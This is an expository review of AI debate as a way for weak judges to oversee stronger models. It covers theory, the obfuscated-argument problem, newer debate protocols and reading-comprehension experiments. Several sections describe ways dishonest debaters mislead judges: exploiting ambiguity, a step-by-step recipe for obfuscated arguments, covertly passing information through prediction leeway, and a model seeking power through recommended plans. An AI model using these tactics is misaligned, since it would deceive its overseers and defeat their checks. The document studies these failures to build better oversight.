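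Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice loses if she can't answer that, or if she switches to Hawaii, because she has then given up on Alaska. Neither lists the beaches or the average temperatures, since a debater does best by going straight to the deciding point.

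The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, a debater facing a strong opponent does best by being honest. Irving and colleagues say that experiments are needed to determine whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

### One path through a very large tree

Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can settle a question with an enormous amount of evidence behind it. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to give separate counts for 1–8 and 9–16 that add up to seven, so she says four and three. The four is right, so Bob challenges the three. She then claims one prime in 9–12 and two in 13–16, and he challenges the two. She claims one in 13–14 and one in 15–16, and he challenges the second claim. Alice must now say which of 15 and 16 is prime, and the judge can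 see that neither is.

If a count is wrong, the count for at least one of its halves is wrong too, so a debater who can always tell which half is wrong will reach a false claim that the judge can check. Four splits are enough for the numbers up to 16, and 100 are enough for the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, which are too many for anyone to list. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number.

Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. They replace the judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can decide only the problems it can solve. If Alice may show it one thing, x, it can also decide problems whose solutions are easy to check. If Bob may then reply with y, the answer to question q is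 yes when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfectly played debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulations that run for exponentially many steps.

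The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. They infer from it that a weak judge need not limit strong debaters, at least in theory.

The judge may not need much time either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits of the question and the debate she has to inspect. In their method, Alice writes out the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, Alice's result for it and its two inputs. For a calculation with m steps, she reads log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps.

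They prove that if debate can efficiently decide a problem, the judge needs to inspect only some multiple of log n bits, where n is the length of the question. She can't do much better, because a question that depends on every bit of a million-bit input requires her to inspect at least about 20 bits. This reduces only the judge's work. Alice's transcript can still be extremely long, and Bob still has to know which step is wrong. The proof assumes that he has unlimited computing power as well, so he can find it.

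### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models could not hold a useful debate in 2018, so Irving and colleagues tried the game with images. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Both debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns choosing a bright pixel to reveal to the judge, and they could not lie about it.

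| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar free to change digit | Honest debater wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The figures in the last column are impressive because the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about an image. Lying was much easier for a debater who did not have to commit to a wrong digit and could choose whichever one the revealed pixels suggested.

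A search program chose each of the debaters' moves after exploring 10,000 continuations, and it could query the judge directly. The experiment shows that honesty was usually the winning strategy in this game, but because the debaters weren't trained, it doesn't show that debaters would learn that strategy through training.

The lies that still worked were mostly claims that some other digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules caused this. An honest debater could see that a 5 had dark pixels where an 8 would have a stroke, but it couldn't use them to refute the lie because the rules allowed it to reveal only bright pixels.

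### What an opponent can bring up

Beth Barnes, who tested debate at OpenAI with human players, explained to Filan (2021) how the game might expose a hidden motive. One copy of a model recommends a plan. The other argues that the first recommended it because the plan would give the model a lot of power. If the second copy can support this claim, the judge rejects the plan and training discourages similar ones.

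The judge didn't have to suspect anything, whereas in amplification the overseer, or a model imitating her, would have had to think of asking about power. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, none of GPT-5-mini's subtasks included a question about suspicious behaviour. A debater rewarded for finding fault would have had a reason to mention it. Irving and colleagues similarly argue that debate can work even when finding the right subquestion is beyond human ability, because a trained debater finds it.

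For this to work, though, the opponent has to know the missing fact, put it into words, and convince the judge of it. Using two copies of one model helps with the first requirement. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which they say would make deliberate lies trivial to discover "if not to refute".

Christiano's 2020 argument applies to the other two requirements. In principle, a debater that has learned from a million contracts that a certain phrase tends to lead to litigation could defend this the way it would defend a count of primes. It would state how often the phrase led to litigation in the first half of the contracts and in the second half, and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. About 20 halvings would reduce the dispute to a single contract. But Barnes pointed out that an efficient model doesn't keep a record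 of how well each rule of thumb did on each training example, so neither debater could say which half was wrong, or even supply honest figures. She thought debate would be extremely inefficient at extracting this kind of knowledge, if it worked at all.

The judge also has to be good enough to follow the argument. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate worked better than advice from a single model only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

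### Physics puzzles and slippery words

OpenAI tested the game on people before trying to train models with it. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates over physics puzzles between two people who understood them. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges were online workers who had answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test correctly but had missed at least one easy physics question.

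Free discussion went badly because dishonest debaters avoided precise answers and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of their case. A judge who doesn't understand the physics can't tell which objection to pursue, but the debaters often can. The researchers therefore had each debater support an answer with separate claims, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. A debater could give up a small part of its score to choose the claim. This is worthwhile for a debater who knows where a real mistake is, but a liar attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding one.

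Then the dishonest debaters began to exploit ambiguity. One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when a floating iceberg with an air bubble inside it melts. A debater might argue that the iceberg's displacement increases, and that the water must therefore rise. If her opponent disputes the first claim, she says "the iceberg" means only the ice. If he disputes the second, she says it includes the air. Each meaning makes one claim true, but no single meaning makes both true.

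The fix was *cross-examination*. The organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. Because the copy was saved before the opponent's attack, it can't choose whichever meaning avoids that attack. If its answers are consistent, the opponent attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If they vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. People can't be copied, so in one version for human players, the questions went to a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement.

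In theory, cross-examination also extends what ideal debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Barnes told Filan that it was the rule she was most pleased with. But cross-examination only helps against a debater who changes her story, and the next problem arose with debaters who didn't need to change theirs.

### One false step in a hundred

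The dishonest debaters found they could build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know its conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody in the debate can find. The honest debater uses a test to show that the number is not prime. The dishonest one picks a value X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but knowing which would be a step towards finding the factors. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would succeed, because a judge could learn to distrust an argument that depends on such a hard search. They also give a recipe for making less obvious misleading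 arguments.

1. To defend a false statement F, pick a related statement A that has about an even chance of being true.
2. Claim that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which.
3. Support each claim in the same way, using new statements that also have about an even chance of being true.

Two claims become four, then eight, and still only one of them is false. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, and any particular one is more than 99% likely to be true.

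If an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, a judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Checking ten different steps gives her a 10% chance, and she must check 90 to have a 90% chance. That is nearly the whole argument, and debate was supposed to save her from reading that much.

Finding nothing wrong gives her very little evidence that the argument is sound. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that all 100 steps are sound and that exactly one is false. She should be 50.3% confident in the argument after finding one step sound, 67% after 50, and 91% after 90.

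No simple rule solves the judge's problem. If she accepts any argument whose checked step holds up, the dishonest debater wins 99 debates out of 100, and training rewards the model for making more of these flawed arguments. If she rejects any long argument in which one mistake would be fatal, honest debaters lose whenever they need such an argument to establish the truth. A dishonest opponent can always say that a sound argument has a flaw somewhere, and an honest opponent says the same about an obfuscated argument, so the objection doesn't help her tell the two kinds of argument apart.

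In the physics debates, honest arguments were this fragile. One had about 30 claims, with less than half of the tree written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any of its final claims was roughly 100% versus 96%. To side with the honest debater on claims like these, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

### What the honest debater knows but cannot show

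A reader suggested that the honest debater could argue that the other side's case looked obfuscated. The reply was that this suspicion may be hard to justify. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will be clean, but she can't prove this to a layperson in a few steps.

The loss of knowledge is therefore wider than the case of the litigious phrase suggests. That debater had no explicit argument to give, but in an obfuscated debate there may be a complete argument for the truth, and a person could follow every step. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything with such an argument, however long. They now think that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short enough or because only many errors together could overturn it.

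The PSPACE theorem assumes that the honest debater can always find the false step, so it doesn't help him when he can't. If both debaters have realistic computing power, Barnes and Christiano estimate that debate can only establish answers to problems in the class MA. These are problems with proofs short enough to write out in full, which a judge can check quickly using some randomness. The debaters could write out arguments that short and have a model trained to imitate the judge check every line.

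*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calculates how many steps a debate takes in a formal model where AI debaters can reason in larger steps than people can judge. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 of its own steps, and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. A debater who knows which of the original 1,000 steps is wrong can ask for only that one to be expanded, so the debate takes about 2,000 steps. But if the dishonest side has filled the transcript with answers that neither debater can check directly, and exactly one is false, the honest side may have to expand them all, which brings the debate back to a million steps.

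The physics debates are weak experimental evidence. Barnes and Christiano report that they could apparently construct obfuscated arguments for every puzzle they studied, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. Barnes told Filan that the team had written and looked over a number of these arguments, and that nobody else should necessarily consider the matter proved. She said that some of the arguments might look suspicious to her in mechanics, which she knew something about, but that she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics. People will often be in that position when they judge a more capable AI.

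Even so, she concluded that debate was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) still describes obfuscated arguments as a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work, and is among the papers that have since proposed rules to get around it.

### The same problem without an opponent

Amplification has no dishonest debater, but an overseer can run into the same difficulty by accident. A reply in the discussion of *Debate update* describes the equivalent as splitting a question into subquestions, some of which the model doesn't know how to answer. The overseer can't always distinguish the resulting tree of subquestions from one that leads to the right answer without expanding the whole tree.

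Suppose she wants to know whether F is true and happens to split the question into the 128 claims from the recipe. The model can't settle any of them, but it assigns each a high probability, so it answers yes every time. She combines the answers and concludes that F is true, and distillation trains the next model to say yes to F. If she had asked the original model about F directly, it might have answered no, because it had learned from experience that statements like F are false. The process has replaced something the model had learned with an error, even though the overseer reasoned correctly and each answer was a sensible guess.

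She could ask the model for the probability that each answer is right. If it assigns 127 in 128 to each and she treats the answers as independent, the chance that all 128 are right is about 37%. That is a useful warning, but she would get the same figure for a sound set of 128 claims to which the model assigned the same probabilities. If she rejects every tree with a low figure, she will reject sound ones too. If she has the model break down each claim further, it can support both true and false claims with more answers that are each almost certainly right.

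## Debate rules designed to defeat untraceable errors

Under the 2018 rules, an honest debater can lose when he knows that an argument contains a mistake but can't find it. Between 2023 and 2026, theorists proposed three new sets of rules to protect him. In *doubly-efficient debate*, Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that Bob can check. In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob estimates how likely each step is to be true and never has to name a false one. A protocol from October 2026 lets Bob reject an argument if too much depends on a few of its steps. All three come with proofs that debaters do better by being honest, but each proof covers only some arguments, and perhaps none covers the knowledge that worried Christiano.

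### People as a black box

The proofs treat human judgement as an *oracle*, which in complexity theory is a box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step without revealing how it reached the answer. A lawyer's judgement is a little like this, because she can say whether a clause is fair to her client, but nobody could write down the exact procedure she used to decide.

This limits what theorists can prove. In 1992 Adi Shamir showed that one untrusted computer, with no opponent, can convince a far weaker one of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. His result requires an exact mathematical description of the computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the result is false for computations that consult a black box.

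*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the difficulty using a calculation that puts 1,000 unrelated questions to the oracle, where one wrong answer would change the result. A lone prover could lie about any of them, so the verifier would have to ask all 1,000 again. An opponent can save the verifier this work by pointing to the lie, and the 2018 theorem about debate and PSPACE still holds when an oracle is added, but the opponent has to know where the lie is.

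### Writing the whole argument out

Doubly-efficient debate makes sure that he can find out. In its simplest form it has three moves.

1. Alice answers the question and writes out every step of her reasoning, including a prediction of each human judgement it relies on.
2. Bob names a step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking people if necessary.

The name refers to the work required of both the debaters and the judge. If the reasoning takes T steps, an honest debater needs only about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions people must answer stays the same however long the argument is. Both debaters can consult the oracle too, which in practice means predicting what a person would say. These predictions take no human time, so Bob can go through Alice's steps one at a time until he finds the false one.

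Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to judgements on which people may disagree. In their example, a researcher wants a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three quarters of human raters would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes her prediction, raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

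Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes that if the probability of each judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of ratings grows with K². For an argument of T steps, K can be roughly as large as T, and the method saves human effort only when K is well below √T. Even with K = 1, the formula in the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis might reduce this a great deal.

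Alice's predictions only have to be close enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use this leeway to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter while still winning with a correct verdict.

The main limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge, even though the judge will look at only one step. A complete argument that the phrase tends to cause litigation would have to go through a million old contracts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful AI system may reach answers quickly by methods that can't be written out at a manageable length, and they leave open how to supervise such a system.

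Letting Alice argue in her own large steps and expand only the disputed one would shorten the debate, but it would bring back obfuscated arguments.

### Estimating the chance of a mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) keeps the large steps and gives the debaters different jobs. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator.

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
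2. Bob gives the probability that each subclaim is true. His estimate for a later one can depend on whether the earlier ones hold.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice earns a reward when Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named, and loses when it is wrong in the other direction. Until the last round, the test is whether Bob's estimates for the new subclaims fit his estimate for the claim they support. In the last round, a person decides.

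In the argument with 100 necessary steps, exactly one step is false. Bob can't find it, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being true, and adds that if the first 99 hold, the last one must be false. Together, his estimates imply that the argument fails. To earn much, Alice would have to pick a step where he is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the false one is either. The step she picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only one percentage point.

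Now suppose that Alice's claim is true and Bob gives it a 10% chance. If he then gives honest estimates for her subclaims, those estimates imply that the claim is very likely, and Alice collects a reward for having said that 10% was too low. If he also lies about a subclaim, she picks that one and he faces the same choice again, until a person settles it. The rewards grow each round, so Alice gains more when Bob's lie is exposed than she lost in all the earlier rounds.

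This fails if Bob can split one large lie into many tiny ones. Suppose Alice has a true claim that rests on 100 necessary steps. Bob gives each step a 99% chance of being true and treats the steps as independent, so he puts the claim's probability at only 37%. That is far too low, but Alice can't show that he is off by more than one percentage point on any step.

The proof that an honest Alice wins therefore requires a *stable* argument. For some small ε, changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε must change the probability of the claim by less than half of ε. An argument from independent evidence can satisfy this. Suppose the majority of nine studies decides a question. If each study has an independent 90% chance of being right, the majority is right 99.9% of the time, so a 10% chance of error in each study leaves only a 0.1% chance of error in the conclusion.

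Alice also needs to know the answer to every subclaim she uses. If she does and her argument is stable, she can guarantee herself a minimum reward against any Bob. If she lies, some Bob can keep her expected reward close to zero, whether or not her argument is stable. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, Alice may be unable to establish something true, but she still can't gain by lying.

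A Bob who can defeat a dishonest Alice is hard to obtain. He needs more computing power than she has, by a factor that includes 2^(2q) when she uses q subclaims at a time. With ten subclaims, that term is about a million, so the theory allows only a few at a time. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists reducing this advantage as an open problem. The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that nobody could run, because every step uses the true answers. Developers would have to find him by training.

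Bob also has to know what Alice knows. A reader commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), asked what would happen if Alice could see a flaw that Bob could not. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with the same rules of thumb. If Alice were much stronger or very different, she might steer the debate in ways that Bob couldn't counter.

### Barnes's doubts

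Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the mathematics but thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. She thought the difficulty had always been rejecting obfuscated arguments without also rejecting honest ones. As she understood the stability condition, it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps to be correct. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

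Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, asked whether the result should still significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem. They might not have realised that obfuscation makes true claims harder to establish but need not let false ones through. Keeping false claims out is a gain in safety, but Barnes's objection matters more to someone worried about missing knowledge, because a true claim that can't win a debate never enters the judge's verdict. Brown-Cohen and Irving say they have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

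Barnes still saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She thought the people in her physics experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a protocol might test whether the debaters understand an argument well enough that they would notice which part was false. The judge could then trust some long and fragile arguments. But Barnes noted that even this would leave out knowledge for which models have no human-understandable argument.

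### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models under the prover-estimator rules. Both debaters started as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a tiny model by current standards. They debated whether a proposed answer to a reading-comprehension question was correct, and larger commercial models stood in for the human judge.

In each round of training, the pair held three debates on every claim in a batch. The researchers then adjusted the estimator to make its probabilities better match the judge's verdicts on the subclaims. After every fifth round, they used reinforcement learning to reward the prover for exposing bad estimates and reaching correct answers.

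Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and in a sample debate it gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds.

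Guan and Hou conclude that a protocol can reward honesty at equilibrium and still give models no practical way to learn it. They may be right, since the 2025 proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training will find him. But their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that the models were too weak to break a claim into sensible parts. They list the small models, the shallow debates and the lack of any measure of obfuscation among the experiment's limitations. Because the prover hardly changed, the experiment also didn't test whether a capable liar would fail. It does show that a developer would first need debaters that can make coherent arguments and an estimator that can assign reasonable probabilities to them.

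### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

The October 2026 protocol requires less of Bob. Li and colleagues let Alice break her claim into subclaims and say which are true. Without having to judge whether any of these answers is right, Bob then either objects that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption in a research paper. Everyone has agreed to accept it if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption doesn't have majority support, at most half of the papers really support it, so she has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. Those papers are among the two thirds she counted. If Bob picks one of the papers she counted at random, his chance of catching her is at least

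(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

After 16 independent attempts, her chance of escaping is about 1%. Bob doesn't need to suspect any particular paper.

But if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single misreported paper could decide the outcome, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rules he can object to the decomposition instead, and Alice loses.

*Fractional block sensitivity* extends this idea to any way of combining answers. Bob looks for sets of subclaims that would reverse Alice's conclusion if all their answers were wrong. He gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, keeping the total as small as possible while making the weights in every such set add up to at least 1. That total is the sensitivity, ρ. He then picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ.

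If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false answers must form one of these sets, because correcting them would reverse the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. This table applies the calculation to 99 papers.

| Alice's report | Rule for accepting the claim | Fewest misreported papers if the claim is false | Sensitivity, ρ | Bob's chance of picking one |
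|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support it | At least 50 must | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 papers support it | At least 50 must | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 support it | All 99 must | 1 | 99 | 1% |

The last row has the structure of an obfuscated argument. Bob can calculate its sensitivity from the way Alice combines her answers, even if he doesn't know how to check them.

A debate may go through several levels, because the claim that a paper is correct needs support of its own. With d levels, a false claim survives unless Bob picks a false answer at each one, so a single debate catches Alice with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. To catch her almost certainly, the organisers repeat the debate a number of times of order

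ρᵈ log n,

where n is the length of the question. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her answer.

With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, ρᵈ is 4³ = 64, and the organisers need 293 debates for a 99% chance of catching a lie. If Alice splits each claim into 99 subclaims, the full tree ends in 99³ = 970,299 questions. Doubly-efficient debate could reduce the judge's work to one of these questions, but the debaters would still have to write out the whole tree. Each extra level increases the saving, but it also increases the number of debates needed, because ρᵈ grows too. At ten levels, ρᵈ is 4¹⁰, which is more than a million.

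### Honesty on every question

The 2026 protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but has a stronger guarantee. Honest play is a *dominant strategy*, meaning neither debater can do better by playing differently, whatever the opponent does, so Bob uses the same strategy against every Alice.

The 2025 result relies on a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here Alice commits, and the proof constructs a Bob to respond to her particular strategy. A different Alice may need a different Bob, so as Alice changes during training, Bob may have to keep learning how to beat her. Li and colleagues argue that training for a dominant strategy is much more stable.

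The 2025 guarantee also holds only on average. If ε is 1%, an Alice at equilibrium answers more than 96% of questions correctly, provided almost all of them have stable arguments she can make. The theorem doesn't identify the questions she gets wrong, and one of them could be about a contract with a ruinous clause. The 2026 protocol has a worst-case guarantee, which means that on every question, honest play by Bob will expose a false answer if the organisers repeat the debate often enough.

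Barnes's objection still applies, because the new protocol rejects the same fragile arguments as the old one. Organisers can allow more of them by accepting a higher ρ, but this requires more debates. An honest argument with 30 necessary claims at each of three levels would need a ρ of 30, and 30³ is 27,000.

### The limit for black boxes

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better while it treats human judgement as a black box. They imagine a checker who can see Alice's entire tree of subclaims, has an honest Bob to help, and can choose each question for the oracle after hearing the earlier answers. Suppose every claim in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then for any checker who asks m questions, there is a way for the main claim to be false that changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most

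m / ρᵈ.

A checker who wants to be right 99% of the time when ρᵈ is 64 therefore needs at least 63 questions. No matter how the checker chooses its questions, errors in some set of answers it is unlikely to examine could reverse the conclusion. The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them.

This bound applies to each particular tree, so it rules out a protocol that is faster on only some of them. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires giving up the black-box assumption, which all earlier theoretical work on debate shares. They find it implausible that anyone could read the code behind human judgement, as Shamir's theorem would require. They hope a weaker assumption about its structure will be enough, or that a protocol can make better use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems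 as Alice.

Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, a single prover with limited computing power can convince a verifier who asks the oracle just one question. They see this as a first step towards handling oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. For a database, a standard construction produces such a polynomial by extending the database's answers to new inputs. The same construction seems hard to apply to people, because the new inputs would not correspond to questions that anyone could ask them.

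Their other result keeps the black box and avoids sensitive calculations. Suppose a conclusion stays the same when up to 5% of the oracle's answers are wrong. The conclusion can then be false only if more than 5% of the answers are wrong, in which case 60 random checks will find a wrong answer more than 95% of the time. The prover must also show that it asked the right questions, which takes most of the work in the proof. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. An opponent may therefore be unnecessary once an argument is robust. However, this protocol needs a complete description of the calculation at the start, whereas debaters can develop their arguments as they go.

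An oracle's answers are also correct by definition, whereas people can be wrong. One reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary imagined judges who always find gloomy claims improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she could steer the debate toward a claim that people reliably misjudge. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue, and UK AISI lists it as an open problem for prover-estimator debate. Adding more raters would not help, because they would share the bias.

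### Do intuitions have stable arguments?

Nobody has proved that knowledge based on intuition has a stable decomposition. The 2025 paper gives the most general positive result. If enough independent evidence supports every human judgement in an argument, Alice can make the argument stable by replacing each judgement with a majority vote over that evidence. John von Neumann used the same idea to build reliable machines from unreliable parts.

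The protocol can't check that the evidence is independent. Ten studies that used the same faulty data would look like ten independent pieces of evidence, though they should count as one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that an argument made stable in this way is safe only if the evidence really is independent, so someone has to establish that by other means.

Pfau proposed a test case that depends on research taste. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem but the judge doesn't, and they debate whether the proof uses another specific theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof a textbook author would find natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here.

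The contract example suggests that sensitivity may not be the main obstacle. Suppose Alice claims that most of 999 weak cues in a contract point to a lawsuit, and counts 520 that do. If her claim is false, at least 21 of those must be wrong, so the claim's sensitivity is about 25. To support a single cue, she might say that it gave the right answer in 1,300 of 2,500 old contracts, a claim with a sensitivity of 26. The product is about 650, so a few thousand debates would expose a lie with high probability, though the full tree has 2.5 million questions at the bottom. A thousand weak cues can therefore make a reasonably stable argument, because no single cue matters much.

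But Alice must be able to name the cues. If they exist only as patterns of activity inside a model, she has no subclaims to offer, and none of the three protocols helps her put them into words. She would also need an archive to look up each cue's record, and no archive shows whether a contract really served the client.

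## Can a judge who knows less pick the right side?

The theorems about debate assume that the judge can settle one small disputed step correctly. Most experimenters have asked a looser question that requires no training. They have existing models or people argue for opposite answers, let a judge read the whole exchange, and count how often she picks the right answer. This requires questions that the experimenters can answer and the judge can't, so they either hide a text from the judge or use a judge that is weaker than the debaters.

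### Hiding the story

The hidden-text experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Both debaters read the story, and one defends the right answer while the other defends a wrong one. The judge sees only their arguments and short quotations, which software marks as genuine if they match the text. She can't answer from general knowledge, because the stories are fiction. The researchers can also show the story to another judge to measure how well a fully informed judge does.

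In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate with a control they call *consultancy*, in which a single consultant argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can question him. They meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model outputs whatever persuades the rater and nobody contradicts it. A judge who always or never believes the consultant scores 50%, so to do better she has to work out for herself when he is lying.

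The first results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave online workers 90 seconds with each story. Well-chosen quotations made them more accurate, but adding an argument for each answer did not. Counter-arguments didn't help either. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges with up to five minutes got 74.8% right from the story and quotations, and about 72% when they also read arguments. Michael and colleagues then hid the whole story from judges and recruited most of their debaters from a university debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, but when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs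 Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with AI debaters. Human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided, while model judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked.

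Quotations explain much of this pattern. Michael and colleagues' human debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, and that was usually enough for the judge to reach the right verdict. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent would have had every reason to quote it. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater overlooked evidence that would have helped their case, so better debaters might produce more correct verdicts.

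Khan and colleagues tested this by having models write up to 16 versions of each argument and use the most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasion helped the honest side more than the dishonest one, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The finding about debaters is the most encouraging result for debate, because a developer can train for persuasiveness without knowing the right answers. The finding about consultants may explain why judges did so well with GPT-4 as a consultant in the earlier study. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended a wrong answer, and judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended a right one.

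Even so, debate passed on only part of what the debaters knew. Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 92.5% when it could read the story. By the measure Burns and colleagues used for students of weak supervisors, debate closed about 62% of the gap between the judge's score with no help and its score with the text. Kenton and colleagues found that every judge they tested did best with the text.

### The same information and a weaker judge

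Kenton and colleagues also tested questions in mathematics, coding, logic and science where nothing was hidden from the judge. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debated the answers, and the judges were weaker models or Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. GPT-3.5 did slightly better after reading a debate than when it answered alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse after reading a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro. Kenton and colleagues suspect that these models had a lot of training in answering questions and very little in judging debates.

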